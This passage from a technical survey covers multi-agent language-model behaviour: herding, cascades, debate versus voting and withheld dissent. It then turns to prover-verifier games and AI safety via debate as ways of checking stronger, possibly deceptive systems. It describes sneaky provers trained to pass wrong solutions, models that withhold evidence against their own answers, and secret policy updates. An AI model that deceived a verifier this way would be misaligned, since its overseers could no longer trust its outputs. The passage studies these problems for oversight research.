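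Seeing the counts moved the recommendations of all 13 models away from their independent judgement. Hashemi and colleagues measured the shift with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The average across models was about nine times the human figure with unsorted lists and four times with sorted ones. The eight models without extended reasoning diverged more than the five reasoning models, by a factor of 2.4 with unsorted lists and 3.2 with sorted ones. With sorted lists, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

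In sorted worlds, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, for every model. Human crowds partly corrected themselves over time. In 15 of 16 human worlds, the second half of the downloads matched independent taste more closely than the first half did. Among the language models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change in sorted worlds was close to zero. Even the reasoning models, which herded less, did not reliably correct themselves, though they might have done so in a longer run.

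The comparison with people is rough, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark. The human participants listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Each agent also had an assigned persona with an age, a country and favourite genres, but these personas may not vary as much as real listeners do. The comparison among models is more reliable because they all had the same task. Divergence fell as general capability rose, and none of the 13 models was among the strongest by the time the study appeared.

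Songs have no right answer, so the experiment measured departures from independent taste rather than errors. An agent could recommend only the four songs it had picked to read, so the counts influenced which songs it read as well as what it thought of them. When agents could pick 12 songs, the herding decreased but did not disappear.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises a broader objection to herding experiments. In one earlier experiment, a single model read made-up totals of its peers' choices, in a format so close to the classic studies that strong models recognised the purpose. When agents instead had to infer opinions from a round-table conversation, the herding shrank and sometimes vanished. The song experiment avoids the problem of invented totals because its counts came from real choices, but it still displayed those counts explicitly.

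Observing peers can also do harm without herding. In the experiments of *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), agents repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs and could watch their peers. Watching helped a simple algorithm, but agents running GPT-OSS-20B earned about half as much reward per token of text as agents working alone, even though they did not copy poor options.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent

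*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) examines whether testing one agent is enough to forecast what a population will do. The agents, all running the small open model mistral:7b, decided whether to share a political post after reading how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. In this paper, "cascade" means the spread of a post, and the agents had no private evidence to ignore.

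The team queried the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared the post. The fraction of contacts who had shared did not determine how often an agent shared. An agent with 2 of 10 contacts sharing did so at most 1 per cent of the time, while an agent with 20 of 100 contacts sharing did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

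An agent reconsiders each time another contact shares, so its probability of having shared by the end is one minus the product of its probabilities of declining at each step. For example, an agent that shares with probability 0.2 at each of three steps has a total probability of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Using these probabilities and a standard theory of spreading on networks, Baumann and Starnini predicted the results of full simulations with 1,000 agents, including roughly how many initial sharers would set off a large cascade. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts failed, with the largest errors on networks where a few agents had very many contacts.

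The agreement results partly from the experiment's design, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. The experiment also used only one model and four posts. Still, the method does not assume that agents respond optimally. It measures their policy and calculates the consequences, so it works even when a population is not in equilibrium.

### Discussion compared with voting

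In many systems, the agents all answer the same question at the same time, read one another's answers, revise over several rounds and then vote. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, although the agents cooperate rather than argue as opponents before a judge. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that, in a simple model of this process, each agent's belief in the right answer is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

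In the model, each agent answers as if drawing a ball from an urn. Suppose five agents each start with 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability 0.7. After each round, an agent adds one ball for every answer it saw, including its own. On average, the first round adds 3.5 right balls and 1.5 wrong ones, so the expected share of right balls stays at (7 + 3.5)/15 = 0.7. The actual share falls to 0.6 if only two of the five answers are right and rises to 0.8 if all five are.

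Voting, by contrast, turns a small advantage for each agent into a large one for the group. In this example, a majority of five independent agents is right 84 per cent of the time. With more than two possible answers, the vote becomes almost certain to find the right one as independent voters are added, provided each agent is more likely to choose it than any other answer. This holds even if fewer than half the agents choose it.

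Discussion can reduce this benefit even when it leaves average beliefs unchanged, because it makes the agents more likely to be wrong at the same time. In the urn example, one round of discussion lowers the accuracy of the vote from 83.7 to 82.6 per cent. If discussion made all five agents agree while each remained 70 per cent accurate, the vote would be only 70 per cent accurate.

Choi and colleagues compared the methods on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model. The table shows average accuracy, and the discussion figure for each model comes from the best of their nine discussion set-ups.

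| Model | One agent | Best discussion | Vote without discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the gap between discussion and voting comes from a single arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99 per cent and this discussion set-up scored 76. The two were level on the other six benchmarks. After five rounds of discussion, the arithmetic score fell to 67 per cent, below the 81 per cent of a single agent. This is hard to reconcile with beliefs that stay the same on average.

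### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires that an agent's peers have, on average, the same belief as the agent, which is true of identical copies that all see one another. It also counts answers without weighing the reasoning behind them, so a proof and a lucky guess each add one ball, and no agent finds a mistake by rereading its own work. An agent in this model learns what its peers tend to say, whereas the reviewers in the cascade model treat a verdict as evidence about the program.

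Discussion can therefore help if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it, and Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83 per cent. This method requires knowing the right answer in advance. Two practical versions used the majority's answer as a guide instead. They improved discussion but still did not beat Qwen's simple vote on average.

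*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replied with two changes, the first of which is to sample ten answers and start the discussion from a varied set of five. This raised the chance that at least one starting answer was right from 79 to 91 per cent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 per cent for Llama. Beliefs remain a martingale afterwards. The proof that variety helps assumes that success becomes no less likely as the number of distinct answers grows, which need not be true. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the most varied set of five contains all three wrong answers and only two right ones. The share of right answers falls from 70 to 40 per cent before the discussion starts.

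In the second change, agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and give confident answers more weight. If agents tend to be more confident when they are right, the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the urn example, if right answers add 1.2 balls and wrong ones add 0.8, the expected belief rises from 0.70 to 0.73 in one round. Language models are often confidently wrong, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the agents to report their confidence accurately and to use other agents' reports.

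With both changes, Qwen scored 36.1 per cent and Llama 35.2 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 33.5 and 29.0 per cent for majority voting. Agents that started from varied answers and were trained to pick the best one, but got no reward for accurate confidence, scored 35.3 and 35.0 per cent, so stated confidence contributed little of the gain on this test.

Other replies also add a source of upward drift in beliefs. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to criticise what they read, and proves that beliefs improve on average if the criticism favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which discussion beats a majority vote. The advantage of voting shrinks when the agents make the same mistakes. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) addresses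 this problem by looking for cases where the minority is right.

### When a minority can rescue the group

A vote cannot correct a majority that starts out wrong, but a discussion sometimes can. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. Suppose almost everyone holds the wrong answer. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability *c*, and if it does, it comes to believe the majority's answer with probability *a*. When agents voice dissent, others reconsider, and *γ* is the net rate at which this leads to the right answer. In each round the correct minority is multiplied by

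1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*,

so it grows only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the group can recover if agents hide fewer than 55 per cent of their disagreements. If reconsidering is as likely to lead away from the truth as towards it, *γ* is zero and the minority cannot grow, however openly agents speak.

Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models on puzzles in which the group had to combine private clues to find the answer. They compared what each agent told the group with its answer to a separate private query. When agents were instructed to answer honestly, they hid dissent less and the group gained more from discussion. When they were instructed to value cohesion, they hid dissent more and the group gained less. In a follow-up with four models, forcing agents always to state the majority's answer removed nearly all of the gain. Forcing them never to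 hide dissent helped only GPT-4o mini, because the other three already gave the same answers in public as in private.

Switching off extended reasoning in the same model also increased the gain, because agents with reasoning more often adopted the majority's answer in private too. But in the song experiment, reasoning models herded less. That experiment compared different models, so general capability may explain the difference, and recommending a song does not require combining clues. In the puzzles, the reasoning models also disclosed clues that supported their own answer and withheld those that did not. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) proves that voting and discussion are both less informative than direct access to all the agents' private evidence.

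## Does it matter whether the prover or the verifier fixes its policy first?

The agents in those discussions all wanted the group to find the right answer. In other arrangements, one system gains whenever a second system accepts its answer, whether or not the answer is right. Computer scientists call the first system the *prover* and the second the *verifier*. They usually assume that the prover is more capable but only the verifier is trustworthy. Whoever builds such a pair has to decide which policy to fix first, because one order gives the verifier reliable proofs and the other may give it no information.

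### A game between two networks

The terms *prover* and *verifier* come from *interactive proofs*, which complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s. A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and *sound* if no prover can convince it of a false one. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a game between two neural networks.

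In one task, the verifier has to decide whether a small picture contains a blue plus sign, but it can examine only part of the picture. The prover sees all of it and sends the verifier a message. In a good protocol, the prover sends coordinates, and the verifier looks there and answers "yes" only if it finds a blue plus. The prover can point to a blue plus if the picture contains one, but otherwise no coordinates will get a "yes".

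The verifier's output is the probability it gives to "yes". Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, so it loses a lot when it is confident and wrong. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to "yes", whichever answer is correct. If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the prover loses 0.32, using base-2 logarithms. The verifier also loses 0.32 if "yes" is correct, but it loses 2.32 if "no" is correct. The players have the same interest when "yes" is correct and opposite interests when "no" is correct.

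Anil and colleagues assume that at least one policy available to the verifier is complete and sound. The question is whether the players will settle on such a policy.

### The eight orders of play

In this game, choosing a policy means choosing a network's weights. The players can choose at the same time, or either can go first. The instance (an input and its correct answer) can become known before, between or after their choices. That makes eight possible orders. In the table, a "good protocol" is one that is complete and sound.

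| Order | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, then instance | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
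| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Instance, then both at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |

Half of the orders fail because the verifier already knows the instance when it chooses its policy. If the picture contains a blue plus, the verifier can adopt the policy "always answer yes", which gives it zero loss on that picture without any message from the prover but is useless for the next picture. Anil and colleagues call this the *trivial verifier*.

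In the two successful orders, the verifier commits first, and the prover chooses its policy either before or after it sees the picture. Suppose the verifier commits to looking at the coordinates and accepting only if it finds a blue plus there. The prover then does best by pointing to a blue plus whenever there is one, and the verifier's loss is zero. If the verifier chose an unsound policy, the prover would find the false claims that it accepts. An incomplete policy would reject some true claims whatever the prover sent. Either policy would give the verifier a positive loss when it could have zero, so neither can be part of a verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium.

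The logarithm complicates this argument slightly. A perfectly sound verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0 on every false claim, which makes the prover's average loss infinite whatever the prover does. The prover then has no reason to prove even the true claims, and the argument works only if an indifferent prover does what the verifier prefers. If the verifier instead always gives both answers at least a tiny probability, the prover's loss is finite and it strictly prefers to send valid proofs.

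When both players choose their policies at the same time, the good protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is babbling, in which the prover sends the same coordinates for every picture and the verifier ignores them. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem, because neither player can adopt a better protocol alone. A verifier that fixes its policy first can escape babbling by announcing a better policy, because the prover will adapt to it.

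### What a prover reveals when it leads

If the prover fixes its policy first, it may choose to make its messages useless. Anil and colleagues call this *flood-the-zone*, after the media tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot tell what is true. They prove with a small example that this can happen. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the claim is that it is 1, and the verifier sees only the message. The prover can send either the input itself or a blank. If it always sends the input, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0 whenever the input is 0, and the prover's loss is infinite. If it always sends a blank, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 and the prover's loss is 1, so the prover commits to sending the blank.

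The same thing happens with any other set of messages. Let *μ* be the share of claims that are true, and let *q* be the verifier's belief that a claim is true after it reads a message. A verifier that minimises its logarithmic loss reports exactly *q*, so the prover's average payoff is the average of log *q*. By Bayes' rule, the beliefs must average out to *μ*. The logarithm is a concave function (its curve bends downwards), so Jensen's inequality gives

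average of log *q* ≤ log *μ*,

with equality only if every message leaves the belief at *μ*. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing. If half the claims are true and its messages move the verifier's belief to 0.9 or 0.1 equally often, it loses 1.74 on average instead of 1.

The order matters because it determines how the verifier interprets a blank message. If the prover goes first, the verifier knows that the prover sends blanks for true and false claims alike, so it doesn't count a blank against the claim. If the verifier goes first, it can commit to treating a blank as a "no", and the prover then has to prove whatever it can.

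### Persuading a judge who must say yes or no

A prover that fixes its policy first will reveal something if its payoff has a different shape. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who gains 1 if a judge convicts and 0 otherwise. The judge gains 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one, and so convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence (we again break ties in the leader's favour, here the prosecutor's). Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly.

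If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the judge acquits everyone without an investigation and convicts 30 after a perfect one. The prosecutor can get 60 convictions with an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant with a "guilty" result is then guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. If more innocent defendants received that result, the probability would fall below 0.5 and the judge would convict nobody.

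The judge knows exactly how the investigation works but gains nothing from it. The judge decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, the same as if it had acquitted everyone. The prosecutor gains only by committing to a reporting policy before seeing the evidence. A prosecutor who could choose the report afterward would always report "guilty", and the judge would ignore it.

This prosecutor reveals something, while the prover with a logarithmic payoff reveals nothing, because their payoffs have different shapes when plotted against the receiver's belief. The most a sender can achieve is the height, at the prior belief, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below its payoff plot. The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so the concave curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. A logarithm is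 already concave, so the prover's concave curve is the same as its payoff plot, and it gains nothing by sending information.

If the judge instead moves first and commits to convicting only above some higher probability of guilt, the prosecutor has to include fewer innocent defendants in the group it reports as guilty.

| Judge's threshold | Convictions per 100 | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
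| 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 97 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 |

A judge that demands certainty learns whether the defendant is guilty, if a perfect investigation is possible. But it has to keep to its threshold even when that goes against its immediate interest. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, it must acquit a defendant who is 80 per cent likely to be guilty. A judge that decided each case on its merits would convict, and a prosecutor who expected this would go back to the investigation that produces 60 convictions.

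### From yes/no questions to worked solutions

The verifier-first result also applies when the prover writes a solution to a problem and the verifier decides whether it is correct. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), one prover is rewarded for correct solutions in a helpful role and for incorrect ones in a sneaky role. A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, the reward is higher for solutions the verifier rates as more convincing.

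Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-led equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness in this game. If the verifier accepted some incorrect solution, the sneaky prover would find it and the verifier would do better with another policy. The proof assumes that the prover can choose any rule for turning problems into solutions. They acknowledge that language models answer partly at random and can follow only some of these rules, and that training is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Their definition of soundness covers only provers from the same family of models as the helpful one, so a sound verifier might still accept false solutions from a stronger system.

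Completeness in this version requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that a model may fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to others. They therefore use a fixed solver to find an answer and a separate translator to rewrite the solution so that the verifier can check it. A faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator, which knows the correct answer, argues for a wrong one. If the solver is wrong, both translators defend a wrong answer, and the verifier should reject both. Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-led equilibria are exactly the cases in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

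Both theorems count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so they don't rule out right answers that rest on faulty steps. Kim and Lee's proof also assumes that the verifier could choose to be a perfect classifier. A verifier that already knew all the answers would meet this condition without reading any solutions. The theorem therefore describes what an ideal verifier would achieve, and leaves open whether a weak one can check a much stronger solver.

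### When the verifier is allowed to make mistakes

Many useful checks have a small chance of being wrong. Suppose a prover says that two wines taste different, and the verifier cannot tell them apart. The verifier can secretly toss a coin to choose which wine to pour, then ask the prover which it is. The prover always knows if the wines differ, but if they are identical it has to guess, and has about a 0.1 per cent chance of passing ten tests. This works even if the prover knows the verifier's whole policy, because it doesn't see how the coin landed.

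Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that the game of Anil and colleagues does not allow such tests. The prover sends a single message, and the good protocol has to be perfectly sound. This limits the verifier to NP, the class of problems with short proofs that it can check by itself. If the verifier can ask questions and tolerate a small chance of error, it can in theory check everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

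Once errors are possible, a verifier-led equilibrium no longer guarantees a valid proof system, because the verifier in the original game minimises its average loss, while a valid proof system has to work on every input. For example, suppose 1 per cent of claims are unusual and the verifier can choose between two checks. The first is always right about ordinary claims and always wrong about unusual ones, and the second is right 80 per cent of the time about both. A verifier that minimises its average number of errors uses only the first check. Under a logarithmic loss, it would use the second check about 5 per cent of the time and still be wrong about 96 per cent of the unusual claims.

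Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the average with the worst case. The verifier minimises the sum of its highest probability of rejecting a true claim and its highest probability of accepting a false one. The proof system counts as valid if this sum is below 1. In the example, the sum is 2 for the first check and 0.4 for the second, so the verifier now chooses the second.

They prove that, in this game, a valid proof system is equivalent to an approximate verifier-led equilibrium. But the approximation can be very loose. If the lowest possible sum is 0.3, a verifier whose sum is 0.95 still qualifies. In classical interactive proofs, a verifier can shrink such errors by repeating the test with new coin tosses. Repetition helps less when a trained model misjudges a claim because of its weights, since it may make the same mistake every time.

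A verifier can also question two provers separately and compare their answers. In the corresponding theorem, the provers can agree on a joint policy in advance and are treated as one player. This is sensible if they are copies of one model.

The mix of cases in the verifier's training can also make it too strict. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, study a system in which one agent searches for evidence and another either answers from it or abstains. In their model, the second agent accepts evidence up to a threshold of difficulty. If all the adequate evidence in training is easy, the optimal threshold never rises above that level, and the agent rejects harder evidence from which it could have answered. Adding enough hard but adequate examples raises every optimal threshold.

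### When the follower may misread the leader's policy

So far, the follower has known the leader's policy exactly. Now suppose a verifier can be strict or lenient and a prover can be rigorous or sloppy. A strict verifier rejects sloppy work, and a lenient one accepts everything. The verifier gains 2 from rigorous work and nothing from sloppy work, and being strict lowers its payoff by 1. The prover gains 2 if the verifier accepts its work, and being rigorous lowers its payoff by 1. The table lists the verifier's payoff first.

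| | Prover is rigorous | Prover is sloppy |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier is strict** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| **Verifier is lenient** | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |

Being lenient is a dominant strategy for the verifier. If both choose at once, the prover expects this and is sloppy, and the verifier gets a payoff of 0. If the verifier can first commit to being strict, and the prover sees this, the verifier gets 1.

Now suppose that the prover misreads the verifier's choice 1 per cent of the time. If it is certain that the verifier is strict, it will treat any sign of leniency as a misreading and be rigorous anyway. The verifier can then be lenient and get a payoff of 2, so the prover was wrong to be certain. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for the verifier to be lenient and the prover to be sloppy whatever it sees. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows more generally that,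 in leader-follower games without randomisation, even slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this holds only if the players cannot randomise. If they can, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one, provided there is little noise. In our example, the verifier is strict 99 per cent of the time. The prover is always rigorous when it sees strictness, and is rigorous 49 per cent of the time when it sees leniency. Because the verifier is occasionally lenient, the prover can no longer dismiss a sign of leniency as a misreading. The verifier gets 0.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

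But the equilibrium in which the verifier gets 0 still exists, and the theory of Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment in which people played four versions of a game like Bagwell's that differed in the quality of the signal. The behaviour of experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction. The follower may also be able to spend resources to observe the leader more precisely. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, proves that contests in which the second player chooses how precisely to observe the first have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

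Noise of this kind undermines a commitment only if the leader would like to break it. In the original prover-verifier game, checking a proof doesn't reduce the verifier's payoff, and every verifier-led equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The verifier has no reason to abandon a complete and sound policy, so that policy remains part of an equilibrium even if the prover observes it imperfectly. But announcing the policy no longer rules out the equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover's messages. And if checking uses up resources, as it did for the reviewer in the first example, the verifier again has a reason to stop checking.

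### When the follower has only a sample of past behaviour

Outsiders rarely see the weights of a commercial model, so they have to estimate its policy from some of its outputs. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, analyse a follower that watches a leader act *N* times and responds optimally to the observed frequencies. Unlike Bagwell's follower, this one has no prior belief that could override what it sees.

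In one of their examples, the leader takes a certain action with probability *p*. It gets *p* if the follower estimates this probability at 1/2 or less, and −*p* if the estimate is higher. If the follower observes *p* perfectly, the leader should choose exactly 1/2, for a payoff of 1/2. But if the follower estimates *p* from an odd number of actions, its estimate is too high half the time, and the leader gets 0 on average. More observations don't help, because the estimate is still equally likely to fall on either side of 1/2.

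The leader can solve this problem by keeping some distance from the boundary. We can calculate the best choice for different sample sizes:

| Number of observations | Payoff from *p* = 0.5 | Best *p* (approximate) | Payoff from the best *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 1,001 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Perfect observation | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Muthukumar and Sahai prove that the problem is common. When the best commitment is randomised and the leader's payoff drops suddenly at that point, as it does in most games that are not zero-sum, part of the loss remains however large the sample size *N*. They also give a method for choosing a safer commitment, whose shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*. In simulated security games with five targets and random payoffs, the safer commitments did much better on average than the textbook ones, even with many observations.

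A leader needs no safety margin in a zero-sum game, because its commitment is already calculated against the response that is worst for it, so a follower's mistakes can only help. It also needs none if it commits to doing the same thing every time, because every sample of its behavior then shows the same policy. A verifier that checks every proof is therefore easier to trust on its record than one that checks two thirds of them at random.

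Sampling also limits a prover that leads. The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly at the threshold of 0.5, so a judge that has to estimate the investigation's reliability from past cases will sometimes put the probability of guilt slightly lower and acquit. A careful prosecutor would therefore aim for a higher probability, such as 0.6, which reduces convictions from 60 to 50 in 100 and raises the judge's correct decisions from 70 to 80.

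Updates shorten the useful record, because outputs from before a model was replaced are evidence about a policy that no longer exists. If a provider replaces its model after every hundred or so visible decisions, and followers discard the old record, the leader in the table never gets beyond about 0.38. A secret update could let a verifier with a record of strictness become lenient and get 2 instead of 1 until the provers noticed. Provers that know this can happen have less reason to trust the record.

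### When some choices look the same from outside

Some parts of a policy may leave no trace in the record. A log can show how often a verifier accepted a proof, but not whether it read the proof first. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) models this by grouping together the leader's actions that the follower can't tell apart. The leader can build a reputation for how often it acts from each group, but within a group it will always choose the action that suits it best, because the follower can't see which one it chose.

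In his example, the leader chooses among four actions and the follower chooses between A and B. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower chooses A | Follower chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses *a*** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Leader chooses *b*** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Leader chooses *c*** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Leader chooses *d*** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower sees nothing, the leader plays its dominant strategy *a*, the follower plays B, and the leader gets 2. With full commitment, the leader plays *a* and *b* with equal probability. The follower then chooses A, and the leader gets 6.5.

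Suppose the follower cannot distinguish *a* from *b*, or *c* from *d*. The leader can no longer credibly promise to play *b*, since *a* is always better for it and looks the same to the follower. But it can still commit to playing *c* or *d* half of the time. In the best outcome for the leader, it mixes *a* and *d* equally, and the follower mixes A and B equally. The follower's mixture makes *c* and *d* equally good for the leader, so the leader has no reason to secretly swap one for the other. The leader gets 3.5, which is more than it gets without commitment but far below 6.5.

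Partial commitment can also leave the leader worse off than no commitment. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader that can commit to a set of actions but not to a specific action within it. A developer is in a similar position if it can fix some of a model's behaviour now but has to leave the rest to later updates.

In one example, two firms, a leader and a follower, choose how much to produce. If they choose at the same time, the leader produces 0.45 and earns 0.12. With full commitment, it would produce 1 and earn 0.40. Suppose instead that it can only promise either to produce between 1/8 and 1/3 or to stay out of that range, with 1/8 itself still allowed. If it promises to stay out of the range, the follower may expect it to produce just 1/8, and will produce a lot itself. The leader would then like to produce 0.23, but it has promised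 not to. Its best remaining choice is 1/8, as the follower expected, which earns only 0.02. To avoid this, the leader promises to stay within the range, produces 1/3 and earns 0.08.

That loss is possible because one of the two promises leaves a gap in the middle of the leader's options. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that if the available promises divide the options into unbroken intervals, the leader gets at least as much as in its worst equilibrium without commitment.

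## In what kind of equilibrium does honesty win a debate?

When an AI system's argument is too long or too difficult for a verifier to check alone, a second system can look for errors in it, so that a human judge only has to settle the points on which the two systems disagree. This kind of debate has a winner, unlike the discussions among cooperating agents described earlier. Researchers have proved that honesty wins such debates under several sets of rules, but the proofs use different solution concepts, and some of the results are much stronger than others.

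### A game of perfect information

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic game. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, but both debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either of them to lie.

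"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing over where to go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones. Everyone sees every statement, so backward induction applies, and optimal play is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A debater that opens with a poor answer can expect its opponent to name a better one, so it does best to open with the best answer.

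Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to show how much a weak judge could learn from optimal play. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. If one debater makes a single statement, the judge can settle any question in NP by checking a proposed solution. If an opponent can reply, the judge in effect answers the harder question of whether some statement survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another layer to that question. When the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal play lets the judge answer every question in PSPACE.

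For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers have at most 100 digits. The first debater states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then divides that half the same way. After about 330 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. An opponent can never catch a debater that gave the true total.

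Whether the debaters commit to their answers also matters. Irving and colleagues used a search program to approximate optimal play in a game about handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels of each image, and was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, one side argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name its digit at the start, but 74.4 per cent if the liar could win with any wrong digit.

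### Conditions for truthful play

The PSPACE result assumes a judge that can follow the debate to its end. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) study a judge that sees only *N* facts about the world from each debater. Debaters cannot lie about these facts. The judge then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and the debater whose answer is closer to that belief gets the higher payoff. Kovařík and Carey call a debate *truth-promoting* if every Nash equilibrium leads to the true answer in every possible world.

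If each debater can reveal *N* facts, their debate is truth-promoting when the answer depends on at most *N* facts, because an honest debater can reveal them all whatever the opponent does. With *N* + 1 relevant facts, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a plan is safe only if ten components all work, and the judge initially gives each component a 50 per cent chance of working. All ten work, but each debater can reveal only five facts. The honest debater shows that five components work, the opponent reveals five irrelevant facts, and the judge gives the plan a 1 in 32 chance of being safe.

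This judge ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, it would draw conclusions from the opponent's failure to point to a broken component, just as the owner's agent did from a missing test log.

Debate can fail in different ways on other questions. If the answer depends on whether the number of faulty components is odd or even, each new fact can reverse it, and the judge learns nothing reliable about the answer until the last fact is revealed. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising doubts that each take its opponent a turn to dispel.

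Debates work better when each fact is independent evidence. The order of speaking then makes no difference, each side presents its strongest evidence, and there is only one equilibrium answer. But that answer can be wrong if the debate is short. Suppose twenty pieces of evidence each double the odds that a claim is true, and three pieces each divide them by eight. If the judge starts at even odds, all the evidence together would move the odds to 2,048 to 1 in favour of the claim. If each side presents only three pieces, the judge ends up at 64 to 1 against it. The judge reaches the right answer only if each debater can present at least ten pieces.

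### Speaking in turn or at the same time

When debaters take turns, nobody can answer the last speaker. In Kovařík and Carey's model, if two optimal debaters give different answers, the one who speaks second gains exactly the difference between the answers. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest testing a debate's design by reversing the order of speaking, and distrusting the design if the payoffs change much.

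Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could speak at the same time in each round. This treats both sides equally, but the game no longer has perfect information, and its Nash equilibria may require the debaters to randomise. Suppose a liar has two false arguments left for the final round, and its opponent has time to rebut only one. An opponent that hears the argument first can rebut it and win. If they speak at the same time, the opponent has to guess, as in matching pennies, and the liar wins half the time. Another way to treat both sides equally is to hold two debates with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's work.

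### Scores that do not add up to zero

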